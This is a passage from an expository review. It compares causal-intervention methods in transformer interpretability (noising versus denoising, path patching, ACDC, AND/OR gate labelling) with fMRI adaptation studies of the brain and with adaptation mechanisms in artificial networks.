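Noising and denoising rank the heads differently, and neither ranking is the correct one. The four backup heads that most resemble name-movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. The nine heads that detect the repeated name are all in the top 26 by noising, but only one is in the top 26 by denoising.

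The sign of INT doesn't identify a head's partners, because it measures the head against everything else at once. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have the negative INT one might expect of backups, although they don't respond to the loss of the name-movers. Head 11.2 responds most, yet its INT is almost exactly zero. (These figures are averages over very different prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.)

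### Swapping along a single path

An experimenter can find out which later units a unit A acts through by restricting the swap to one connection. In *path patching*, one chosen later unit receives A's corrupted value, while all the others receive A's clean value. This is easy in a transformer because each later unit's input is a sum that includes A's output. The experimenter subtracts A's clean output from the chosen unit's input and adds the corrupted one.

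Here are the effects of noising A in the toy circuits, first everywhere and then along one path at a time:

| Circuit | All of A's paths | Only the direct path from A to Y | Only the path from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Suppression | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column matches ablating A with B frozen, since in both experiments B behaves as if A were intact. The last column shows that in the backup circuit, corrupting only what B receives switches B on while A is still contributing, so Y rises from 1 to 2. The loss along one path and the gain along the other cancel, so swapping the whole of A has no effect. Additive, AND and suppression have the same values here, but they already differ in the table of noising and denoising effects.

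Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish two other arrangements. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Swapping whole units can give the same result in both cases, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

Testing paths by hand is slow. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads, MLPs, inputs and output at the level of detail that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the search:

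1. Start with the whole network and visit its units in order, from the output back to the input.
2. At each unit, take one incoming connection and replace the value it carries with the corrupted one.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the intact model's, using *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

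The connections that remain are the circuit. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on the IOI task instead of KL divergence, ACDC missed the negative name-movers, because removing a harmful head doesn't lower the score. KL divergence counts any change in the predictions, but even with it, ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds. On two Tracr programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from a corrupted input, and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Conmy and colleagues also point out that the published circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who mapped them probably included some unnecessary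 connections and missed some important ones.

Because of step 4, ACDC also reports only one of two redundant units, the one it tests second. When it tests the first input of an OR, the second is still clean, so the output doesn't change and the algorithm discards the connection. When it tests the second input, the first is already corrupted, so the output fails and the algorithm keeps the connection.

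### Causes that single swaps miss

This is an instance of Mueller's general objection. Researchers who change one unit at a time are looking for units whose removal alone would have changed the output. In the OR case (overdetermination), there may be no such unit. In the backup case (preemption), they will at best find the active unit, and will find the backup only after removing the active one.

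Mueller argues against accepting a few missed units to keep the search tractable, because the omissions won't be random. If a model stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss those kinds.

Another reply is that real networks are continuous, so a redundant unit should still have some effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups seem to replace only part of a lost contribution, and the rest is usually large enough to detect. Mueller answers that a unit can have a very small effect if its target is close to saturation, and that researchers then apply a threshold, which treats the small effect as zero. The IOI data partly support him. Head 9.9 keeps a small positive noising effect, but head 9.6, also a name-mover, has a negative one, so a search for heads that help would reject it.

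The most practical response is to swap in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda propose. Mueller agrees, and would include a unit if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting a high activation into it produces the behaviour. In the toy circuits, this solves the OR case. It doesn't solve the backup case if the injected value comes from the clean run, because B is 0 there. Injecting B = 1 would work, since it raises Y from 0 to 1 on the corrupted input. But the experimenter has to know that B is 1 when active, and the natural way to learn that is to ablate A first.

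Mueller also recommends more varied inputs. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help predict country names. They may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but inputs on other subjects would show that they differ.

Mueller's boulder example, in which influence does not pass along a chain of causes, also applies to path patching. A's effect is sure to pass through B to the output if A can set B to any of its possible values and B lies on every path from A to the output. The residual stream makes the second condition very unlikely for a single head or neuron, for the same reason that INT is hard to avoid.

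A search that requires every unit to affect the final output will therefore miss some units that compute intermediate steps. Marks and colleagues had mapped a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. It contained a feature in layer 3 that represents "the next item in a sequence", but no inputs to that feature. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the score Y. He found features for individual numbers in the earliest layer, then features for lists of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences. The drawback of such a search is that it produces a much larger circuit. He also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test data more than the general mechanism.

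Some philosophers would change the definition of a cause instead. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose, roughly, that one event causes another only if both occur and the first still leads to the second once we set aside the information about whether the second occurs. They argue that this handles overdetermination and preemption better than counterfactual tests of what would have happened otherwise. The proposal resembles denoising, which also starts without the effect and adds a candidate cause. Mueller doubts that theories like this would help in practice, because the causes they identify would be hard to distinguish from strong correlations. He prefers to keep counterfactual tests and interpret them more carefully, since researchers have full control over a neural network.

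### Sorting connections into AND, OR and additive gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn the two directions into a way of classifying connections. They run a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and label each connection by where it appears:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
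| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER (additive) |

The labels help explain why two common tests of a circuit can give different results. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, and *complete* if removing it from the model destroys that behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit must include every input of each AND but only one input of each OR, and the reverse holds for the smallest complete circuit. Both must include all the additive connections. A noising search can therefore find a faithful circuit and still leave out one input of a redundant pair.

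On three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI and Greater-Than, removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of connections. The combined circuits were also more consistent. When Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds, two 5,000-connection IOI circuits from ACDC differed by an average of 127 more connections with noising alone than with the combined search. The difference was 510 for a method that learns which connections to keep. It was only 15 for a gradient-based method, because with noising that method detects neither input of an OR and so misses the same connections every time.

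To check the labels, the researchers removed either one or two connections into the same unit on the IOI task. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this partly follows from the method, since the noising search had already found these connections unimportant. The inputs to an OR came almost entirely from heads with the same function in the IOI circuit, while the inputs to an AND typically came from heads with different functions. This is better evidence that the labels are meaningful, because the search did not use those functions.

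The relative numbers of gates are much less informative. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore scale the two circuits to about the same size. But this makes the numbers of AND and OR connections nearly equal whatever the network contains, because two sets of equal size have equally many members outside their overlap. The share of additive connections also varies with the search method.

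Three labels are also too few for the six toy circuits. If an experimenter tests each connection separately, both connections in the chain count as additive. In the dormant backup, the connection from A to the output also counts as additive, because swapping it alone doesn't activate B. The connection from B to the output appears in neither search. In suppression, A's connection counts as additive and B's as AND, although B reduces the output.

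Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their combined circuits are no more faithful than ordinary noising circuits, and they expect the labels to be most useful for controlling models. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same gates to study how circuits change in post-training, the training a language model receives after learning to predict text. *CLUE* (2025) applies them to *unlearning*, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. It treats additive gates as OR gates in the circuit the model should forget, and as AND gates in the circuit it should retain. Both choices are cautious, because an OR gate stops working only when all its inputs are removed, and an AND gate needs all its inputs to work.

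## Repeating a stimulus: adaptation in the brain

Researchers can't ablate or swap chosen neurons in a healthy volunteer, and they can rarely record from single human neurons. They usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called *voxels*, and a typical voxel contains more than 100,000 neurons. If pictures P and Q raise a voxel's signal by the same amount, they may activate the same neurons or completely different ones.

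*fMRI adaptation* is a way to find out which. It relies on *repetition suppression*, neurons' tendency to respond less to a stimulus they have recently responded to. Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016), in *Repetition suppression*, trace the effect to recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of primates, a late stage of the visual system whose neurons respond to objects. When a light flashed every two seconds for 15 minutes, a neuron's response to it faded. The response had fully recovered after 15 minutes without flashes.

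In the human version, a volunteer sees P and then Q. If the response to Q is smaller than it is after an unrelated picture, the experimenter infers that P and Q activate some of the same neurons. A reduction that carries over from one stimulus to another is called *cross-adaptation*.

The effect of Q depends on whether P came before it, so this is an interaction between two stimuli rather than two units. Drawing a conclusion about neurons requires three assumptions. The first is that neurons respond less when they have just been active, which researchers call fatigue. The second is that fatigue affects only those neurons. The third is that nothing else that could change the response, such as attention or expectation, differs between the conditions.

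### What a 20% drop can mean

Rigotti and Fusi (2016), in *Estimating the dimensionality of neural responses with fMRI Repetition Suppression*, turn the fatigue premise into a formula. In their model, a neuron that responds to P builds up a current that opposes its own firing, in proportion to that response. The current is still there when Q arrives, and it subtracts from the input that Q provides. If the neuron's output rises exponentially with its input, subtracting from the input is the same as multiplying the output by some factor below 1. When the fatigue is weak, this gives

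response of neuron i to Q after P ≈ (1 − c pᵢ) qᵢ

where pᵢ and qᵢ are its normal responses to P and Q, and c is the strength of the fatigue. If the fMRI signal is proportional to the summed activity of all the neurons, then

drop in the response to Q ≈ c Σ pᵢqᵢ

The drop is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both pictures, and zero when no neuron responds to both.

Suppose Q drives 100 neurons in a region at strength 1, and c is 0.5, so full activity beforehand halves a neuron's response. Showing Q twice lowers the total response to the second Q from 100 to 50. Showing P before Q lowers it to 80, a drop of 20, or 40% of the maximum. At least three arrangements would give this total, the most obvious being that P activates 40 of Q's 100 neurons.

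| Arrangement | Activity of Q's neurons during P | Their response to Q after P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: P and Q share 40 neurons | 40 at 1, 60 at 0 | 40 at 0.5, 60 at 1 | 80 |
| Inheritance: they share none here, but share 40 of the 100 neurons that supply the region's input | All at 0 | All at 0.8 | 80 |
| Coupling: P's neurons weakly excite all of Q's neurons through lateral links | All at 0.4 | All at 0.8 | 80 |

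In the inheritance case, 40 of the input neurons respond to Q at half strength, so the input falls from 100 to 80. If each of Q's neurons draws equally on all the inputs and responds in proportion, its response falls to 0.8 even though it isn't fatigued. In the coupling case, each of Q's neurons has been active at 0.4, so it responds at 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

Electrodes in single neurons would distinguish the three arrangements, since Q's neurons behave differently during P in each, but fMRI measures only the total activity. Reversing the order of the pictures doesn't distinguish them either, and it doesn't reveal the direction of a one-way link. If P's neurons excite Q's but not the reverse, P produces a total of 140, with 100 from its own neurons and 40 from Q's. When P is shown after Q, the contribution from Q's neurons falls from 40 to 20, so the total falls by 20, the same amount as before.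 This follows from the formula, because Σ pᵢqᵢ doesn't change when P and Q are swapped.

### Fatigue in single neurons

Sawamura, Orban and Vogels (2006), in *Selectivity of Neuronal Adaptation Does Not Match Response Selectivity*, tested the fatigue premise by recording single neurons in the IT cortex of macaques. Repeating an image reduced a neuron's response. An image that didn't activate the neuron had no effect on its response to the next one. Fatigue predicts both results. But when two different images activated a neuron about equally, the first reduced the response to the second by less than a repetition would have. If fatigue depended only on how active the neuron had been, the reductions would have been equal.

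*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* suggests as a possible explanation that the adaptation reflects selectivity at a neuron's inputs, not at its output. Two images can reach the same neuron through different inputs, so the first image may leave the second one's inputs unadapted.

Cross-adaptation in an fMRI experiment may therefore underestimate overlap. Suppose P and Q share 40 neurons, but P reduces their response to Q by only a quarter, while repeating Q still halves it. The total after P is then 60 + 40 × 0.75 = 90. An experimenter who compares this drop of 10 with the drop of 50 from a true repetition will conclude that the pictures share 20 neurons, half the real number.

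Simple fatigue also has trouble explaining the effect of duration. If fatigue caused the suppression, a picture shown for longer should cause more of it, because the neuron fires more in total. Kuravi and Vogels (2017), in *Effect of adapter duration on repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex*, varied the duration of the first picture from 300 to 3,000 milliseconds and found no difference in the average suppression of the response to the second. Showing a picture briefly several times did increase suppression, so it had not already reached its maximum. Longer exposure increased suppression early in the response and decreased it later, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the average.

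Connections between neurons are a further complication. *Rapid face adaptation distributes representation in inferior-temporal cortex across time and neuronal dimensions* (Vahabie, Dehaqani and colleagues, 2017) points out that recurrent connections and the release of neurons from inhibition should produce more complicated patterns than plain suppression. In the worked example, P's neurons might normally inhibit Q's. Once fatigued, P's neurons would inhibit Q's less, and Q's response would rise. A rise of 20 would exactly hide the effect of 40 shared neurons.

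### Comparing twelve models of adaptation

Even if single neurons don't follow the fatigue rule exactly, it might describe a whole population well enough. Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018), in *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural* *scaling*, compared it with the main alternatives. They considered four ways in which repetition might change a neuron's *tuning curve*, the graph of its response to a range of stimuli:

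- *Scaling* lowers the whole curve.
- *Sharpening* makes the curve narrower, so the neuron responds to fewer stimuli.
- *Repulsive shifting* moves the neuron's preferred stimulus away from the repeated one.
- *Attractive shifting* moves it closer.

Each change could affect all neurons equally (global), mostly neurons whose preferred stimulus is close to the repeated one (local), or mostly neurons whose preferred stimulus is far from it (remote). This makes 12 models, each with two or three adjustable parameters.

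Alink and colleagues simulated the fMRI signals each model would produce and compared them with real data from two experiments. In one, volunteers briefly saw pictures of faces and scrambled faces, and the researchers analysed a region that responds to faces. In the other, volunteers saw 14-second blocks of striped patterns in two orientations, and the researchers analysed V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They measured six effects of repetition, including the drop in the average signal and the change in how well a classifier could use the pattern across voxels to distinguish the two kinds of stimulus.

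Repetition reduced the average signal in both experiments, but it made the stimuli easier to classify in V1 and harder to classify in the face region. Better classification also occurred in several simulated models without sharpening, although earlier researchers had taken it as evidence that individual neurons become more sharply tuned. None of the six effects was enough by itself to identify a model.

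When the parameters could differ from one effect to another, six models could match the face data and three could match the V1 data. Only local scaling could match all six effects with one set of parameters, and it did so in both experiments. This supports the fatigue rule at the level of populations, because the neurons tuned closest to the repeated stimulus are also the ones that responded to it most.

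But Alink and colleagues tested each mechanism only by itself, and they acknowledge that a mixture, such as global scaling with local sharpening, might fit as well. "Local" here refers to what neurons prefer, not to where in the brain the fatigue begins. All 12 models describe changes in the tuning of a voxel's neurons without specifying the cause, so local scaling could reflect fatigue in those neurons or in the neurons that supply their input.

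### Adaptation inherited from an earlier area

Larsson and Harrison separated these two sources by relying on a difference in receptive field size: neurons in V1 respond to much smaller parts of the visual field than neurons in later areas do. If a later area inherits its adaptation from V1, the adaptation should disappear when the second stimulus appears a short distance from the first, whereas if the later area's own neurons fatigue, it should extend further.

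In *Spatial specificity and inheritance of adaptation in human visual cortex* (Larsson and Harrison, 2015), volunteers saw 24 small patches of moving or striped patterns for four seconds. Half a second later, a new set appeared for one second, either in the same places or shifted by up to 0.825 of a patch width. Each new patch had either the same direction or orientation as the earlier one, or the opposite direction or perpendicular orientation. The difference between the responses in these two cases measured the adaptation specific to that direction or orientation. The researchers excluded two of the eleven volunteers because they had moved too much.

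In most later visual areas, adaptation was as spatially specific as in V1, which suggests that it began in V1. The exception was MT, an area specialised for motion, where adaptation was less specific, but only when the patches contained moving dots. In the model Larsson and Harrison fitted to the data, the adapted zone was 1.78 patch widths wide in MT and 1.03 in V1. They conclude that MT inherits some of its adaptation and adds some of its own.

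With drifting stripes instead of dots, the study found no difference between MT and V1. This is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because adaptation to the stripes hardly declined with distance even in V1, so a difference would have been hard to detect. A study with nine people can also miss small differences between areas.

V1 passed its adaptation on to most later areas, whether or not they were selective for the adapted feature. An area could therefore show adaptation to orientation without containing any neurons that prefer one orientation to another. The fMRI signal may make this problem worse. According to Barron, Garvert and Behrens, it follows the electrical signals produced largely by neurons' inputs more closely than their firing, although most of those inputs come from other neurons within a millimetre or two.

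Some evidence also suggests that adaptation isn't always mainly inherited from earlier areas. Barron, Garvert and Behrens note that adaptation to faces appears selectively in a face area, even though earlier visual areas should adapt to simpler features of the same pictures. They add that MT's own adaptation to motion appears when the interval between the two stimuli is right, but can seem absent when it is too long.

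*A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis in visual cortex* (Sapountzis, Schluppeck and colleagues, 2010) tested adaptation against a method that doesn't depend on fatigue. A classifier learned to tell two orientations apart from small differences in the signal across 100 voxels. It detected small differences in orientation better than adaptation did, but the two methods' estimates of selectivity were very highly correlated across visual areas. We would expect the methods to disagree more often if adaptation were spreading indiscriminately from V1. However, the study had only three volunteers, so it provides limited evidence against such spreading.

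### Attention and expectation

People may pay less attention to the second picture when it resembles the first. If this lowers the response of each of Q's neurons by 20%, the total is again 80, even with no shared neurons. Larsson and Harrison tried to prevent this by giving volunteers a demanding task unrelated to the patches. The volunteers counted how often the letter X appeared in a stream of letters at the centre of the screen, with a new letter every 150 milliseconds. Sapountzis and colleagues used a similar task.

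Expectation is harder to control. If P usually precedes Q in an experiment, the brain may respond less to Q because it predicted Q, not because P tired the neurons that respond to Q. Kok and colleagues, whose study Alink and colleagues discuss, found that predictable stimuli produced a smaller average fMRI signal. Yamane (2024), in *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing*, reports that suppression also occurs when monkeys look around freely and fixate the same object several times. This shows that suppression isn't an artefact of laboratory tasks, but expectation could still explain it, since an animal that looks back at an object presumably knows what it will see.

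The usual safeguard is to show every possible pair of stimuli equally often and in random order, so that volunteers can't use P to predict the next stimulus. This prevents them from learning new expectations in the scanner, but it doesn't remove expectations they already have, which matters when the experimenter has just taught them that P and Q belong together.

### Detecting a learned association

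Such training lets researchers use cross-adaptation to look for new links between neurons. In *Unmasking Latent Inhibitory Connections in Human Cortex to Reveal Dormant Cortical Memories* (2016), Barron, Vogels and colleagues taught volunteers to pair four stimuli, A with B and C with D. In each training trial, volunteers saw one stimulus for 400 milliseconds, then picked its partner from the other three. They trained until they were about 90% accurate, with an average reaction time of around 700 milliseconds. In the scanner, they saw two stimuli in quick succession and pressed a button only if one was unfamiliar. The researchers compared brain responses to associated pairs, such as A then B, with responses to unrelated pairs, such as A then C.

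The stimuli were paired at random for each volunteer, so A and B were on average no more alike than A and C. Cross-adaptation specific to A and B must therefore come from the training, not from overlap or shared inputs that existed before it. It could still reflect new coupling in the region itself, new coupling in an area that supplies its input, or an expectation learned in training.

Fifty-three people took part in four experiments. Three were pilots with nine or ten people each, designed partly to find an association in a region that electrical stimulation from outside the skull could reach. With coloured shapes, cross-adaptation appeared in visual areas right after learning (t = 1.96, p = 0.043). With grey shapes shown in any of four rotations, it appeared in part of the lateral occipital cortex, which represents object shape (t = 2.41, p = 0.024). When the researchers scanned the coloured-shapes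 group again 24 hours later, the cross-adaptation had decreased (t = 2.37, p = 0.045).

### Links that inhibition hides

The simplest explanation for the decrease is that the link between A and B had weakened, but Barron and colleagues proposed another. Studies of rodents suggest that when learning strengthens excitatory connections between two groups of neurons, inhibitory connections strengthen over the following hours until they match the excitatory ones. *Neural inhibition for continual learning and memory* describes this balance as one in which equivalent inhibition cancels, on average, the excitation a neuron receives.

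A balanced link of this kind produces no cross-adaptation. P's neurons still excite Q's, but they also drive inhibitory neurons that cancel the excitation. Q's neurons therefore stay silent during P, don't fatigue, and respond to Q at full strength. The link resembles a dormant backup in having no effect under normal conditions, but here both parts of it are active and cancel each other. With the numbers from the worked example:

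| State of the link | Excitation from P | Inhibition from P | Activity of Q's neurons during P | Response to Q after P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after learning | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 80 |
| A day later, if the link is gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A day later, if the link is balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Link gone, inhibition reduced by 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Link balanced, inhibition reduced by 15% | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 97 |

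A day after learning, measuring adaptation alone can't show whether an excitatory link has been lost or is balanced by inhibition. Reducing inhibition throughout the region distinguishes the two cases, because cross-adaptation returns only if the link is still there. The return is small in this simple sum, but it could be much larger in a real network, where active neurons excite each other.

Barron and colleagues tested this on a fourth group, of 25 people, who learned the rotated grey shapes. After exclusions for sleepiness and movement, 21 remained in the main analysis. They had two blocks of scanning on each of two days. Between the blocks on the second day, the researchers passed a one-milliamp current through scalp electrodes, one of them over the region where the pilot had found cross-adaptation. This technique, *transcranial direct current stimulation* (tDCS), can reduce the local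 concentration of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Measurements in the scanner confirmed that GABA fell during stimulation (t = 2.81, p = 0.006).

The table gives the cross-adaptation results. Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of volunteers gives the effect in standard deviations across volunteers.

| Comparison | t | p | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
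| Cross-adaptation in the first block after learning | 1.80 | 0.044 | 0.39 |
| Fall from that block to the first block of day 2 | 1.93 | 0.034 | 0.42 |
| Rise after stimulation on day 2 | 3.08 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| Rise on day 2 compared with the change between blocks on day 1 | 2.84 | 0.010 | 0.62 |

The return of cross-adaptation is the strongest result. The evidence that it was present at first and then faded is weaker, because the first two p-values are one-sided and would be about 0.09 and 0.07 in a two-sided test. The same effects appeared in the pilots, but the groups were very small.

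People whose GABA fell more also showed a larger return of cross-adaptation (r = 0.49, p = 0.041). None of the other 18 substances the researchers measured correlated significantly with this return. Barron and colleagues argue that they therefore didn't need a sham condition, with electrodes but no effective current, because people whose GABA hardly changed served as the comparison. But volunteers weren't randomly assigned to large or small falls in GABA, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

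Lower inhibition might also strengthen adaptation itself. Kuravi and Vogels (2018), in *GABAergic and cholinergic modulation of repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex*, blocked one type of GABA receptor in the IT cortex of awake macaques by injecting a drug, and found that repetition suppression increased. Suppose the link between P and Q had merely weakened overnight, from 0.4 to 0.1. The response to Q would then drop by 5, perhaps too little to detect. If stimulation raised the fatigue strength c from 0.5 to 0.75, the drop would grow to 7.5 without any change in the link. With no link, the drop would stay at zero. Both explanations therefore require part of the link to have survived, but only Barron and colleagues' requires inhibition to have hidden it.

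They also simulated a network with four groups of neurons, one for each stimulus, to check that their explanation was possible. After the researchers strengthened the excitatory connections between paired groups, activating one group also activated its partner. Inhibitory connections then adjusted until this stopped happening. Weakening all inhibition by 15% restored the joint activity with only a moderate change in background activity, and reductions from about 8% to 40% gave similar results. When the network instead stabilised itself by scaling down its excitatory connections, groups activated each other uncontrollably. The simulation shows that a general loss of inhibition can reveal specific links, but the researchers acknowledge they couldn't verify this mechanism in their volunteers.

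People still remembered the pairs on the second day about as well as at the end of training. This fits a stored but silent link better than a forgotten one. However, the memory test came after the stimulation, which might already have released the link, so the experiment can't show how people recall a pair while the link is silent. Barron and colleagues suggest that recall itself may involve a temporary release from inhibition. *Memory recall involves a transient break in excitatory-inhibitory balance* explores this idea and considers whether the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, might shift the balance.

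### Two overlapping memories

If inhibition keeps learned links silent, reducing it should also make memories interfere with each other. Koolschijn, Emir and colleagues (2019) tested this with seven shapes in *The Hippocampus and Neocortical Inhibitory Engrams Protect against Memory Interference*. On the first day, volunteers learned seven pairs that formed a ring, but weren't told about the ring. On the second day, they learned a ring in which two of the shapes had swapped places, so four of the seven pairs were new. A yellow or blue background indicated which set applied. On the third day, the researchers scanned the volunteers before and after tDCS.

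For pairs that belonged to both sets, cross-adaptation increased with stimulation, and it increased more in people whose GABA fell more. This replicates the earlier result, though Barron was an author of both studies. When the researchers analysed the sets separately, the increase was significant only for the newer set.

To measure interference, Koolschijn and colleagues used pairs of shapes that were wrong for the background on the screen but right for the other one. Cross-adaptation between such shapes suggests that the inappropriate link is active. After stimulation, cross-adaptation increased more in people whose GABA fell more (r = 0.55, p = 0.021). Averaged over both backgrounds, the increase was not significant (t = 1.79, p = 0.087). The increase was clear when the background called for the older set (t = 3.05, p = 0.006, or 0.62 standard deviations in 24 people) and absent when it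 called for the newer one (t = 0.57). They had predicted this difference because they expected the newer links to intrude on the older ones.

In a later memory test, people with a larger increase in cross-adaptation more often made the error of choosing the partner that would have been right with the other background (r = 0.58, p = 0.013). To find out whether stimulation caused such errors, the researchers repeated the experiment outside the scanner with three more groups, who received real stimulation, sham stimulation or none. The real-stimulation group made more of these errors than the group that received none (p = 0.027), but not significantly more than the sham group (p = 0.515). Koolschijn and colleagues conclude that merely expecting stimulation had a similar effect on some people. The scanned volunteers all received real stimulation, so there is no sham comparison for their increase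 in cross-adaptation.

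## Repeated exposure in artificial networks

Adaptation experiments work because neurons respond less after recent activity, but the units in most artificial networks don't adapt this way. In a *feedforward* image classifier, signals run only from input to output. Once training ends, its weights stay fixed and it processes each picture from scratch, so repeating a picture produces the same activations every time.

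For picture or sentence P to affect the response to Q, some trace of P has to remain in the network. Researchers have four main ways to arrange this:

| Method | What P changes | What the experimenter measures | What transfer from P to Q shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in suppression | A fatigue variable in each unit | Activations, or decisions based on them | Q depends on units that P activated, possibly in earlier layers |
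| Brief further training | The weights | Fall in Q's surprisal | Q depends on weights that P's training changed |
| Repetition in a prompt | The activations available while the model reads Q | Rise in Q's probability | The model responds to something P and Q have in common |
| Relearning after damage | The weights of a damaged network | Recovery of Q | Retraining on P changes weights that Q also uses |

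In each case, transfer is evidence that P and Q share resources. It doesn't identify two units that interact.

### Units that tire

Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020), in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, added fatigue to AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers. They kept its trained weights and gave every unit outside the output layer an adaptation state s. At each time step t, the state and the unit's response r are

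s_t = α s_{t−1} + (1 − α) r_{t−1}

r_t = max(0, b + W x_t − β s_t)

Here x is the input from the layer below, W the weights and b a constant. The parameter α sets how slowly the state changes, and β sets how strongly the state suppresses the response. Vinken and colleagues used α = 0.96 and β = 0.7 for every unit in most of their tests, without fitting either value to neural or behavioural data.

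Suppose picture Q gives a unit a net input (b + Wx) of 1, and a blank screen gives it 0. The unit sees Q for 100 steps, a blank for 10, and then Q again:

| Step | Input | Adaptation state s | Response r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first presentation begins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 100, first presentation ends | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 110, last blank step | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 111, second presentation begins | 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

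The second response starts 27% lower than the first. If the first picture is P instead, with an input of 0.5 to the unit, the response to Q starts at 0.86, a drop of 0.14. Showing Q before P lowers the response to P from 0.5 to 0.23, a drop of 0.27. The order matters because this model subtracts the fatigue, whereas Rigotti and Fusi's formula multiplies the response by it. Unequal transfer in the two directions is therefore not evidence of a one-way link between units.

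A unit can also show suppression without tiring itself. Suppose unit C adds the outputs of A and B, which do tire. Picture P activates only A and picture Q activates only B, so C responds at 1 to either picture. C's response to Q is 0.73 if Q came before it, because B has tired, but 1 if P came before it. Sawamura and colleagues found a similar pattern in macaque neurons.

The same pattern developed in AlexNet. Vinken and colleagues show in their supplement that each unit's suppression in the first layer depended on how strongly it had responded to the previous picture. This relationship weakened in deeper layers, and most units in the last layers before the output showed suppression specific to the repeated picture.

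### Effects that resemble surprise and perceptual aftereffects

Vinken and colleagues compared AlexNet with recordings from rats that saw one texture in 90% of presentations and another in 10%. In a later visual area, the rare texture produced a larger response than it did in a control sequence of ten equally common textures, where it also made up 10% of presentations. The higher layers of AlexNet showed the same difference even though the network forms no expectations, so the difference is not by itself evidence of surprise. The network's response to the texture was lower in the control sequence because the variety of other textures caused more cross-adaptation.

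The network also reproduced an aftereffect in which people who have looked at a male face judge the next face to be more female. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise gender from the network's activations before adaptation, then applied it to those after adaptation. In the last layer before the output, exposure to a fully male face moved the boundary between "male" and "female" by about 30 percentage points, so that a face only 20% of the way from male to female counted as neutral. Exposure to a neutral face didn't move the boundary, as in people.

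Most units responded less after adaptation, but units with a strong preference for one gender responded more after adaptation to a face of the other gender. Fatigue can cause this increase by weakening inhibition. Some units also came to prefer a different face, even though AlexNet has no *recurrent* connections, which carry signals back into the same layer or an earlier one. Researchers have often attributed such shifts in preference to these connections.

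To find out where these effects began, Vinken and colleagues added suppression to one layer at a time. Reduced responses and the boundary shift appeared in the layer with suppression. Increased responses and changes of preference appeared only in later layers, whose units had no suppression of their own. These later layers inherited their adaptation from the earlier one, as most later visual areas seem to inherit theirs from V1.

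The amount of suppression also poorly predicted how similarly two pictures activated a layer. Across pairs drawn from 1,000 photographs, similarity and suppression were weakly positively correlated in every layer but the fifth, where they were uncorrelated. The weakness of the correlation may partly come from measuring similarity as the distance between two activation patterns. This distance depends on how strongly each picture activates the layer as well as on which units both activate. Still, the result is a reason not to convert a drop in total response directly into a number of shared units.

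### Fatigue or recurrence?

Vinken and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use fatigue. They trained small networks to recognise drawings hidden in visual noise, after showing the noise alone. Networks with adaptation states learned to suppress the repeated noise and classified 97.9% of drawings correctly, compared with 74.8% for networks without them. Networks with recurrent connections instead of adaptation states did equally well, but failed badly when the researchers changed the kind of noise.

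The same reduction in response can therefore occur because a unit's own earlier activity weakens its response or because units suppress one another, and only the second is an interaction between units. *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* describes a way to distinguish these causes in a living brain. The researchers fitted the AlexNet model's adaptation parameters to each neuron's response to pictures, and activated a small area of cortex with 200-millisecond pulses of light. If a neuron's response declines because of its own earlier firing, the parameters fitted to its response to pictures should also help predict its response to light.

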